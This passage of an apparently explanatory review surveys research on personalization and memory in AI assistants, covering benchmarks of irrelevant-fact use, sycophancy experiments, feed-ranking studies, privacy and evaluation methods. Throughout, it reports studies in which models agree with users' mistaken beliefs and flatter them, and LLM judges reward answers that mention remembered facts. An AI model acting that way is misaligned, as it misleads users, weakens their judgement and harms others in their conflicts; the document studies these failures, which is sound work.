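| Dominate | 98% | 24–96% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though their prompts told them to judge whether each one applied. When there were several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and the models did so in 2 to 6%. Feng and colleagues say that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but four models are weak evidence for a trend. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score on single preferences.

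Pulipaka and colleagues tested whole answers from 18 models. *PersistBench* has 500 invented cases, each with a request and between 4 and 16 stored facts. In 200 cases, facts from one part of the user's life should not affect a request about another, such as schooldays and a medical question. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs should not sway an answer that ought to be objective. The last 100 require the model to use its memory. The table shows how often models failed:

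| Model | Used irrelevant facts | Agreed with stored beliefs | Missed useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | about 97% | 16.5% |

These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and, in the first two columns, counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, used irrelevant facts in 32% of cases when it gave one answer per case and 59% when it gave three. The LLM judge was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 52 cases about irrelevant facts, a human annotator accepted about a third of the answers the judge had failed.

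The differences between models are more informative, since all of them faced the same cases. GPT-4o's low score for irrelevant facts is less impressive given its 53% for useful ones, because a model that rarely uses remembered facts will rarely use irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, so a model can use useful facts without using irrelevant ones as often as Gemini 3 Pro did.

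### Why irrelevant facts get into answers

Many systems turn the request and each fact into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieve the facts whose numbers are closest to the request's. But a fact can be close to a request in meaning without being useful for it, like the woman's taste for strong rhythms. Useful facts can also be far from the request in meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' second stage, similarity of meaning matched the annotators' choices less well than the LLMs did, and keyword matching did worse still.

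Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, studied systems that combine an LLM with a separate memory. They found that the systems retrieved facts even when nothing in memory had much to do with the request. The LLMs then gave each word of the retrieved facts, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the request. Attention here measures how strongly the model draws on each word as it writes. This fits the idea that retrieved facts crowd out the request, but it doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not report testing whether changing the attention improved the answers.

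Feng and colleagues point to "attraction bias", a model's related tendency to repeat words and styles already in its prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences containing the words "reunion" and "lively" pushed the model towards party ideas. In *PersistBench*, models also failed when a request shared a phrase or broad theme with an irrelevant fact, or when they applied the user's traits to someone else mentioned in the request.

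*OP-Bench* measures the combined effect with 1,700 questions about 20 users from a set of long conversations. It covers three kinds of over-personalization: bringing in irrelevant personal facts, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving much the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26 to 61%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory has no personal facts to misuse. Comparing memory systems avoids this problem. With GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval scored 56 out of 100 on *OP-Bench*, while MEMOS, a more elaborate system, scored 42. On a separate test of recalling facts about the user, MEMOS scored 78 and simple retrieval 49. Developers who tested only recall would choose MEMOS without noticing that it over-personalizes more.

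### When the right facts still don't help

In Zhang and colleagues' third stage, the five LLMs received only facts that most annotators had found relevant. The annotators then compared each personalized answer with a generic one, without knowing which was which. They rated the personalized answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. On average, personalization made answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better and answers from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

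LLM judges gave personalized answers higher ratings than people did. Several of them favored answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". People rated these answers about the same as answers that didn't mention the fact. LLMs that mentioned facts more often in their own answers also tended to favor this more as judges, so a developer who relies on such a judge could train an assistant to mention facts just to show that it remembers them. The annotators weren't the people the facts described. To find out whether those people benefit, researchers would need to have them compare answers written with and without the stored facts about them.

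### Stored beliefs

Memory can also make an assistant more likely to tell users what they already believe, which is a form of flattery. Suppose a user once said that index funds are a scam, and later asks how such funds work. The stored opinion should not change the facts in the answer, but in *PersistBench* opinions like this affected most models' answers in nearly every case. The failure rate was highest, at 95%, when the request invited the model to confirm how users saw themselves, and it was 92% both for stated beliefs and for users who claimed expertise. Turning memory off substantially reduced these failures.

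Pulipaka and colleagues consider these cases closer to ordinary use than the ones about irrelevant facts. But both sets came from the same search for failures, so 97% is probably too high for ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues also found a large effect when they asked questions containing factual errors related to the user's profile and scored how well the model resisted agreeing. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

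A user's false belief can be relevant because the assistant may need to correct it, so removing every stored belief from memory would be a poor solution. Such a belief should affect what the assistant explains but not what it presents as true. For example, if the assistant remembers that a patient on warfarin thinks supermarket painkillers are harmless, it has more reason to warn her about ibuprofen.

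### Keeping useful facts while removing irrelevant ones

The simplest remedies work on retrieval or on the layout of the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tried retrieving only facts with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the request, and separately had another LLM choose the facts. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every fact but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and employment. In the best version, the LLM that did the sorting could add headings of its own. All three tests used cases from *PersistBench*, and the table shows average failure rates before and after each change:

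| Change | Used irrelevant facts | Agreed with stored beliefs | Missed useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only very similar facts | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Have another LLM choose the facts | 50% → 31% | Almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |
| Sort the facts under headings | 56% → 47% | 96.5% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |

The strict similarity rule removed the failures mainly by discarding the stored facts. Sorting was the only one of the three methods that reduced the use of irrelevant facts without losing useful ones, and it did so for all seven models, by 8.8 percentage points on average. The gain is modest and depends on each fact belonging clearly to one part of life. Headings would not help the woman who wants to sleep, since both facts about her could easily end up under the same one. Hannoon and colleagues add that real users may build up hundreds of facts, while these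 cases have at most 16.

Training a model on human judgements improves the fourth step directly. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, to match their annotators' majority verdicts. Before training, it judged that "the user is creative" should affect the answer to a simple factual question. Afterwards it reasoned that a basic definition should stay the same. Their published rates imply roughly these results for 1,000 facts, of which people would call about 178 relevant:

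| | Relevant facts selected | Irrelevant facts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 168 | 461 |
| After training | 120 | 76 |

Training removed most of the irrelevant facts but also lost 48 relevant ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which facts are involved. Missing a user's favourite genre of music does little harm, but missing an allergy could put them in hospital, so a developer might accept many needless mentions of allergies to avoid one omission. A measure that counts every mistake equally doesn't reflect this difference in harm.

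Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, looks for clues in how the user worded the request. For each way the user might want a preference handled, it considers two things: how plausible that wish is given the memory, and how likely someone with that wish would be to phrase the request this way. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(wish | request, memory) ∝ *P*(request | wish, memory) × *P*(wish | memory)

Suppose the system's memory of the woman suggests a 70% chance that she wants rhythmic music and a 30% chance that she wants something calm. People who want rhythmic music rarely ask for audio to help them sleep, so say the chance of this wording is 2% for them and 40% for people who want something calm. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 for something calm. The chance that she wants something calm is therefore 0.12 / (0.014 + 0.12), or about 90%, up from the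 30% that the memory alone suggested.

RP-Reasoner has an LLM rank the possible wishes on each count, then adds the two ranks. Ranking is easier than estimating probabilities but loses information. With only these two wishes, each would rank first on one count and second on the other, so the method would choose between them at random. In one comparison, it still raised the share of preferences handled correctly on RPEval from 40% to 52%. It also resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

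## Setting limits on following the user

An assistant can predict exactly what a user will judge relevant and still leave them worse off. The user may be mistaken, or may click on things they would rather not have seen. Showing them more of what they already like may narrow the range of things they see. An answer may reveal something private or hurt someone outside the conversation. A more accurate model of the user can make some of these problems worse.

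### Agreement with mistaken beliefs

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. People tend to find support for their existing beliefs relevant, so a system that follows their judgments of relevance will supply that support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this support can mislead even a perfectly logical user.

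Suppose a woman sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She tells a chatbot that she guesses the first, and it gives her another example, 8, 10, 12, chosen to fit her guess. She would have seen this example even if the broad rule were true, so it isn't evidence for either rule. But suppose she treats it as a random example of the true rule, and it is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, which allows far fewer sequences. Her confidence in the narrow rule would then rise from 50% to 91%, and a second example like it would take her to 99%.

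Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1 for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot behaved | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random examples of the rule | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
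| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instructions raised players' confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. Random examples seem to have helped more than contradiction, so an assistant that contradicts everyone would be a poor remedy. Dropout may explain some of the advantage of random examples, since 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

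In personal conflicts, a chatbot's agreement can also affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got agreement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't separate the harm of agreement from the benefit of criticism.

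Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to reveal the problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a deliberately objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective chatbot than with any other. A developer who optimises for approval may end up training the model to agree with users.

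Warning users about sycophancy does not seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot and showed some of them a banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had no significant effect on how right people felt in a conflict or on their willingness to repair it. The results don't rule out a small benefit.

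### What happens when the model knows more about the user

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the information 14 models were given about a user while keeping the user's message the same. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. An LLM judge counted how often a model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. The judge matched human verdicts about 92% of the time.

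| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of this user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
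| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.5 |

The control conditions show that having a profile or a longer prompt does not alone explain the increase. The right user's profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its average effect was nearly the same at high and medium stakes, so the models did not become more careful when a mistake would matter more. Personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different user, which suggests that a friendly or personal context has some effect of its own.

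The messages were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead collected real conversations from 38 students who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models either these conversations or a summary of them, and asked for advice on ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

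The summaries raised the share of answers that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, and GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly in either case. The summaries came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for much of their effect. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing that instruction, without deleting the assistant's memory.

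Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model the conversations made no significant difference on average. The match became closer only when the model could correctly infer the student's politics, so this kind of sycophancy grows as the model gets better at inferring the user's views.

Training can also encourage agreement before the model knows anything about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the replies people chose and rejected in three preference datasets. In responses to mistaken moral claims, the chosen reply in Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the margin was −2 points. So human feedback doesn't always reward agreement, and developers can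 check whether their data does.

An LLM judge's instructions can accidentally have the same effect. When the researchers asked Claude to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 such values, and with criteria for the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the criteria for the values and 36.9% with the criteria for their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, so typical criteria may do less harm.

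### Varied answers that agree with everyone

A system can represent a wide range of views across its users and still never show any of them a view they don't already hold. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is a weakness in the usual measures of pluralism. Suppose that six people in ten support a new road and four oppose it, and an assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers split six to four, exactly like the population:

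share of answers for the road = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

An assistant that agrees with everyone gives a supporter of the road a chance of 1 of hearing the case for it and an opponent a chance of 0, so it never gives either of them a reason to reconsider. If everyone had a 0.6 chance, whatever their own view, the same overall share of people would hear the case. As with the ten people who wanted A, B or C, the overall share doesn't show what each person gets.

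Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that an assistant should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts with other views or with the evidence, and change its position only for a reason. To test this, they wrote conversations in which a user makes a claim, gets an answer, and then insists without adding an argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's had a good reason behind them.

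These percentages probably make the models look worse than they are. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user was sometimes right. Coders also had to count ambiguous changes as giving in. The argument does not depend on the exact rates. A developer who wants users to encounter other views has to measure what each user sees, as well as the total.

### Clicks that users would not endorse

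A click shows that something caught a person's attention, but not that they were glad to see it. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent, treat the two as the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the difference on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten posts from the engagement-based feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

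Posts in the engagement-based feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile towards the other political side by 0.24. Users wanted the feed's posts very slightly more overall (0.06) but its political posts less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted. The audit shows the ranking's effect beyond that of users' choices of whom to follow, but not whether their attitudes changed for long.

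Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's posts by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following preferences that people endorse may therefore narrow a feed more than following their clicks. However, the re-ranking had only about 20 posts per person to draw on, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced hostility a great deal without giving people more posts from their own side.

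Re-ranking a live feed can also change how people feel about the other political party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Feelings about the other party shifted by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The study does not show which order people would choose.

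### Whether personalization narrows what people see

"Filter bubble" is a common name for the worry that personalization narrows what users see. The narrowing comes from a feedback loop. A system shows more of what a user has clicked, and the user can't click on what it leaves out, so the next round of data makes their interests look narrower than they are.

Several studies suggest that users' own choices matter more than this loop. Milli and colleagues report that researchers once suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading people to extreme channels, but later found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Robertson and colleagues found that during two US elections, people visited more partisan news than Google Search showed them (*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, 2023). These studies observed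 behaviour without changing the algorithm, so they can show how people reached partisan material but not what they would have done with a different ranking.

Search results can also be narrow when the search engine uses no personal data. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people typed queries such as "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects", without noticing that this biased the results. A search engine that closely matches either of the first two queries will mostly return support for what the person already suspects.

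Experiments that turn an algorithm off provide more direct evidence. Researchers who did this on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political sides. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and their findings, published in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), give a reason for caution about such results.

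People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on political attitudes. People had begun to follow conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore fail to detect the algorithm's earlier effects.

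The X experiment is evidence of influence rather than of a filter bubble, because the feed moved people in one direction instead of isolating each side with its own views. The experiment also weakens the distinction between users' choices and the algorithm's, because if a feed has influenced whom someone follows, a system that learns from those follows is partly learning from the feed.

### Private facts and other people

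A personalized answer can reveal the private fact it was based on. If an assistant on a shared family computer suggests alcohol-free wines to a woman who has told nobody else that she is pregnant, the suggestions may reveal her pregnancy to her family even if they never mention it. The pregnancy was relevant and the suggestions may have been what she wanted, so judging relevance better would not have protected her. The assistant also has to consider who else might see the answer.

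A model may infer a personal fact that the user never stated. When Jain and colleagues had models guess students' politics from two weeks of everyday questions, 71% of students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Deleting stored statements about politics would not prevent such guesses while the conversations remain available.

Only the user rates the answer, so the system has no verdict to match from people outside the conversation. When the user asks about a conflict, the other person bears some of the harm from sycophantic advice. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of why users became less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with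 75% after critical advice.

### When competition makes personalization help

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that personalization, which has mostly looked like a risk so far, can also protect users from companies whose interests differ from theirs.

A simplified version of their example has two companies and two customers, Ana and Ben. Each customer wants to pick the right option from many and does nothing if they can't tell which it is. Company 1 earns 1 point if Ana picks correctly and 3 points if Ben does nothing. Company 2 earns 1 point if Ben picks correctly and 3 points if Ana does nothing.

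If each company must give everyone the same information, neither will reveal the right option. Company 1 would gain 1 point from Ana but lose 3 from Ben, and company 2 would gain 1 from Ben but lose 3 from Ana. If they can personalize, company 1 tells only Ana and company 2 tells only Ben, so both customers choose correctly. Each company ends up with 1 point instead of 3, but neither can do better by withholding the information, because it would lose that point too.

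The general result needs two conditions, which Collina and colleagues call Weak Market Alignment:

- What a company gains from one user does not depend on what other users do.
- Each user's interests are a weighted mix of the companies' interests in that user, with no negative weights.

Under the second condition, anything that makes Ana better off must also benefit at least one company. If the companies serve her badly, that company can offer her something better without changing what it offers Ben. The market is therefore stable only when each user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information the companies share.

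The conditions fail if every company profits when users come back and none profits when users are right, because then no company gains by correcting them. The proof also assumes that users pick the company, the questions and the final action that serve them best. Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to admit fault, so real users may not pick the company that serves them best.

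Collina and colleagues checked the second condition by treating demographic groups in opinion surveys as users and language models as companies. Mixtures of the models' answers matched most groups' answers fairly well. This suggests the condition is plausible, but it doesn't show that competition works this way, because the models weren't competing for users.

### Legal and company limits

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. This version does not have to be the default or show items in chronological order. A list of the most popular items would qualify, so users in effect have a right to a shared answer. The X experiment suggests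 that opting out may not undo the influence of earlier personalization, at least within seven weeks.

AI companies have set their own limits on what their models should adapt. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to let the phrasing of an objective question change the facts in the answer. A model may acknowledge why a user holds a view but should not change its own position just to agree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic lets the model adapt its tone and choose what to emphasise, but not mislead people. Claude should state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it, and should encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. These documents describe what the companies want, but in Bhattacharjee's tests, a user profile increased inappropriate agreement in every OpenAI and Anthropic model.

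### What may vary from user to user

A workable rule is that information about a user may change the order of an answer, its wording, its examples and which useful extras it includes. It should not change what the answer presents as true, how certain it sounds, whether it warns about serious harm, or how it treats other people's interests. The answer also should not reveal private facts to anyone the user hasn't chosen to tell.

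Developers can test these limits by giving the assistant the same request with two opposite profiles. Suppose two people with identical houses ask about heat pumps, one worried about the climate and the other about money. One answer can begin with emissions and the other with bills, but both should give the same estimate of running costs and mention that poor insulation would raise them. If either person would decide differently after reading the other's answer, the assistant has probably left out something it should have told them both.

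The rule also has to cover users' claims about past conversations. Hu and colleagues treat agreement with false memories as a separate kind of sycophancy. If a user says "as I told you, I'm allergic to penicillin" and the assistant has no record of it, the assistant should say so but still take the allergy into account.

The rule is hardest to apply when every sentence in an answer is true but the choice of facts is slanted. Comparing the answers given to users with opposite profiles helps, but someone still has to judge which omissions would affect a decision. The rule is also hard to apply to contested values. An assistant can help a religious user live by their faith without telling them that no reasonable person disagrees, but people will differ over which disagreements are reasonable.

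Some users knowingly ask to see only their own side. Because they endorse this narrow preference, a feed can reasonably follow it if they can easily change their mind. But the request shouldn't affect the answers to their factual questions.

Conflicts between people may be the hardest case, because the assistant usually gets only one side and cannot check it. Staying neutral is risky too, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The assistant can ask how the other person would describe what happened, and make clear that its advice depends on one person's account.

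## Testing the system against users' own judgements

To test whether a system follows its target, a developer needs human judgements that were not used to build the system. The target determines whose judgements to collect.

### Agreement with a panel

When the target is consensus relevance, developers usually have several people label new items and count how often the system matches the majority label. The score is hard to interpret because individual labelers also disagree with the majority. A system that matches the majority 75% of the time might do so more or less often than a typical labeler.

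Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, solve this by putting the LLM on the panel:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the LLM's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one.
4. Repeat many times. The LLM passes if the mixed panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) is less than 10% above the human panel's in at least 95% of the repeats.

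If the human panel's alpha is 0.50, for example, the mixed panel's may fall to about 0.45. About 100 items are often enough. An earlier version, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to label every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

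An LLM can pass the test even if it fits a small group badly, because the label it replaces comes from the whole pool. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group that matters.

A looser check is whether the system's grade falls within the range of people's grades. In the Brazilian legal collection, Fernandes and colleagues found that the auditors' grades differed by one step on 225 pairs, and that every LLM matched at least one auditor on at least 73% of these. But two of the three grades counted as correct, so random guessing would succeed 67% of the time. The overall mix of grades was more informative. Every LLM called fewer documents irrelevant than any auditor did.

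### Distance between distributions

For a distributional target, the developer collects many judgements of each item and measures how far the predicted share of each judgement is from the actual share. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this for tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm.

For labels without an order, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and true shares. If a system predicts 50%, 30% and 20% for the ten people, its distance from the true split of 60%, 30% and 10% is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. For grades, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the shares would have to move. If everyone gives a page 5 out of 6, a prediction that everyone gives it 4 has a distance of 1, and a prediction of all 1s has a distance of 4. The Manhattan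 distance is 2 in both cases.

Small panels make good predictions look worse than they are. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a post ironic. Five people picked at random will split exactly 60 to 40 only about 35% of the time, and their average Manhattan distance from the true shares is 0.33, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by that much on average. In the irony task, which had about five verdicts per post, the best system's average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for predicting the most common distribution every time. Some of the best system's apparent error may therefore come from the small panels, although the effect is weaker for posts that most people agree on.

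The developer also has to measure the distance within each subgroup, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out overall. Each subgroup needs a large enough panel of its own. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends comparing distributions to choose an LLM judge when instructions allow several reasonable ratings but raters had to pick one.

### Four comparisons for an individual target

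An individual target requires verdicts from the users themselves on new requests. A high score is not enough, because a system can agree with a user for reasons that have nothing to do with that user. It should beat four alternatives:

| Alternative | What it would mean if the system did no better |
|---|---|
| A generic answer | The personal information did not improve the answer |
| The consensus answer | A shared standard would serve this user equally well |
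| An answer based on another user's profile | Any profile would have helped as much |
| The user's own most frequent answer | The system has learned a habit, such as often choosing "neutral" |

Comparing a personalized system with a consensus baseline can reveal that personalization has failed completely. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a recommender that used written user profiles. For each user, it had to rank one item the user had chosen above 99 others. It scored 0.51 to 0.54, where random ordering would score about 0.5. Ranking items by popularity scored 0.70. Another method, which learned from users' past choices, reached 0.81, so the data contained useful information about individuals.

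Always predicting the most common label can also be hard to beat. In a separate part of the competition, teams predicted each annotator's own labels. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than this baseline, with errors of 28.9% against 31.6%. Leonardelli and colleagues report that examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winning system, while demographic details made almost no difference. The test covered only annotators who were also in the training data.

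Choosing another user's profile takes care. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a model to sort news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from the user's history, then replaced the history:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
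| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The 10-point gap between the user's own history and a random user's overstates how much the user's history helps, because a random user's articles are about different topics and make the model perform worse than it does without any history. The user's own history improved results by only 2.3 points over a model trained to work without one.

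The advantage also shrank for new users. In a separate experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data, but by 0.65 points for people outside it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. News categories are less personal than relevance, so these numbers may not carry over to relevance. A developer should still test on new users, compare each user's own profile with a similar user's, and train the generic system separately instead of just deleting the profile.

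*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) uses another control that keeps the topic fixed. It shuffles a person's past ratings among the same items, so the history still shows what they rated and how generously they rate, but not which items they liked.

### People judging answers written with their own memories

Zhang and colleagues had strangers compare personalized answers with generic ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had the people whose memories the assistant used make this comparison. Its 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, picked at random, answer once with the memories and once without.

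An LLM then selected the 15 pairs per person in which the memories had made the largest difference. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive from each pair, without being told which one had used memory. After quality checks, 821 verdicts remained.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the one without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
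| Use them where relevant and appropriate (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under ordinary instructions, memory made no clear difference on average, since the gap of about 3 points could be due to chance. The strongest personalization did worst. Because the researchers picked pairs of answers that differed greatly, these percentages don't measure how often memory helps or harms in everyday use, where the two answers would often be nearly the same.

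The results behind the average also differed by model. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48% to 37% and GPT-5.2's by 44% to 35%, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 60% to 31%.

Two of the published examples suggest when memory helps. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The assistant with memory worked out that "them" meant a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night, while the assistant without memory had to ask what "them" meant. The person slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The assistant with memory scheduled the work for noon, when that person is usually most productive, but the person found the generic plan from the assistant without memory "much better". Neither person gave a reason, though the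 generic plan was also more detailed, with a final rehearsal and a backup check.

### LLM judges compared with the users

The researchers then tested whether automatic judges could predict these choices, using the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one answer "much better". Participants had chosen the answer with memory in 45% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, given the request, the memories and both answers, chose it in 67%, and a standard reward model chose it in 81%. When the researchers removed the memories from the reward model's input, it chose that answer in 20%, so it had been rewarding answers for matching the memories in its input.

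GPT-5.2 predicted the user's choice 58% of the time, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always choosing the answer without memory. Giving it explicit criteria for good use of memory raised its accuracy only to 60%.

A model trained on other participants' choices did better, at 72.8%. It scores each pair on 12 features and learns how much weight to give each one. It gave the most weight to more headings and greater length, followed by how relevant the memories were to the request. Assumptions about the user that the request didn't support counted against an answer. The weights are the same for everyone, so the model represents a shared standard for using personal information rather than each person's taste.

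Part of the system's success may come from recognising which model wrote the answers. The published figures imply that always picking the side users usually preferred for that model would have been right about 64% of the time.

Other studies report much higher agreement for LLM judges, but with people other than the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority view of a group of graduate students 90% of the time when all judged from the same user profile. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators applied the same written criteria for each user and agreed on 97.5% of pairs. These results show that LLMs and people read a profile in much the same way, but not that the user would agree with either.

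A test should also let every judge rate two systems as tied. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators rated two systems "about the same" 22% of the time, while two LLM judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Such judges would pick a winner where many users see no difference.

### How accurate a prediction could be

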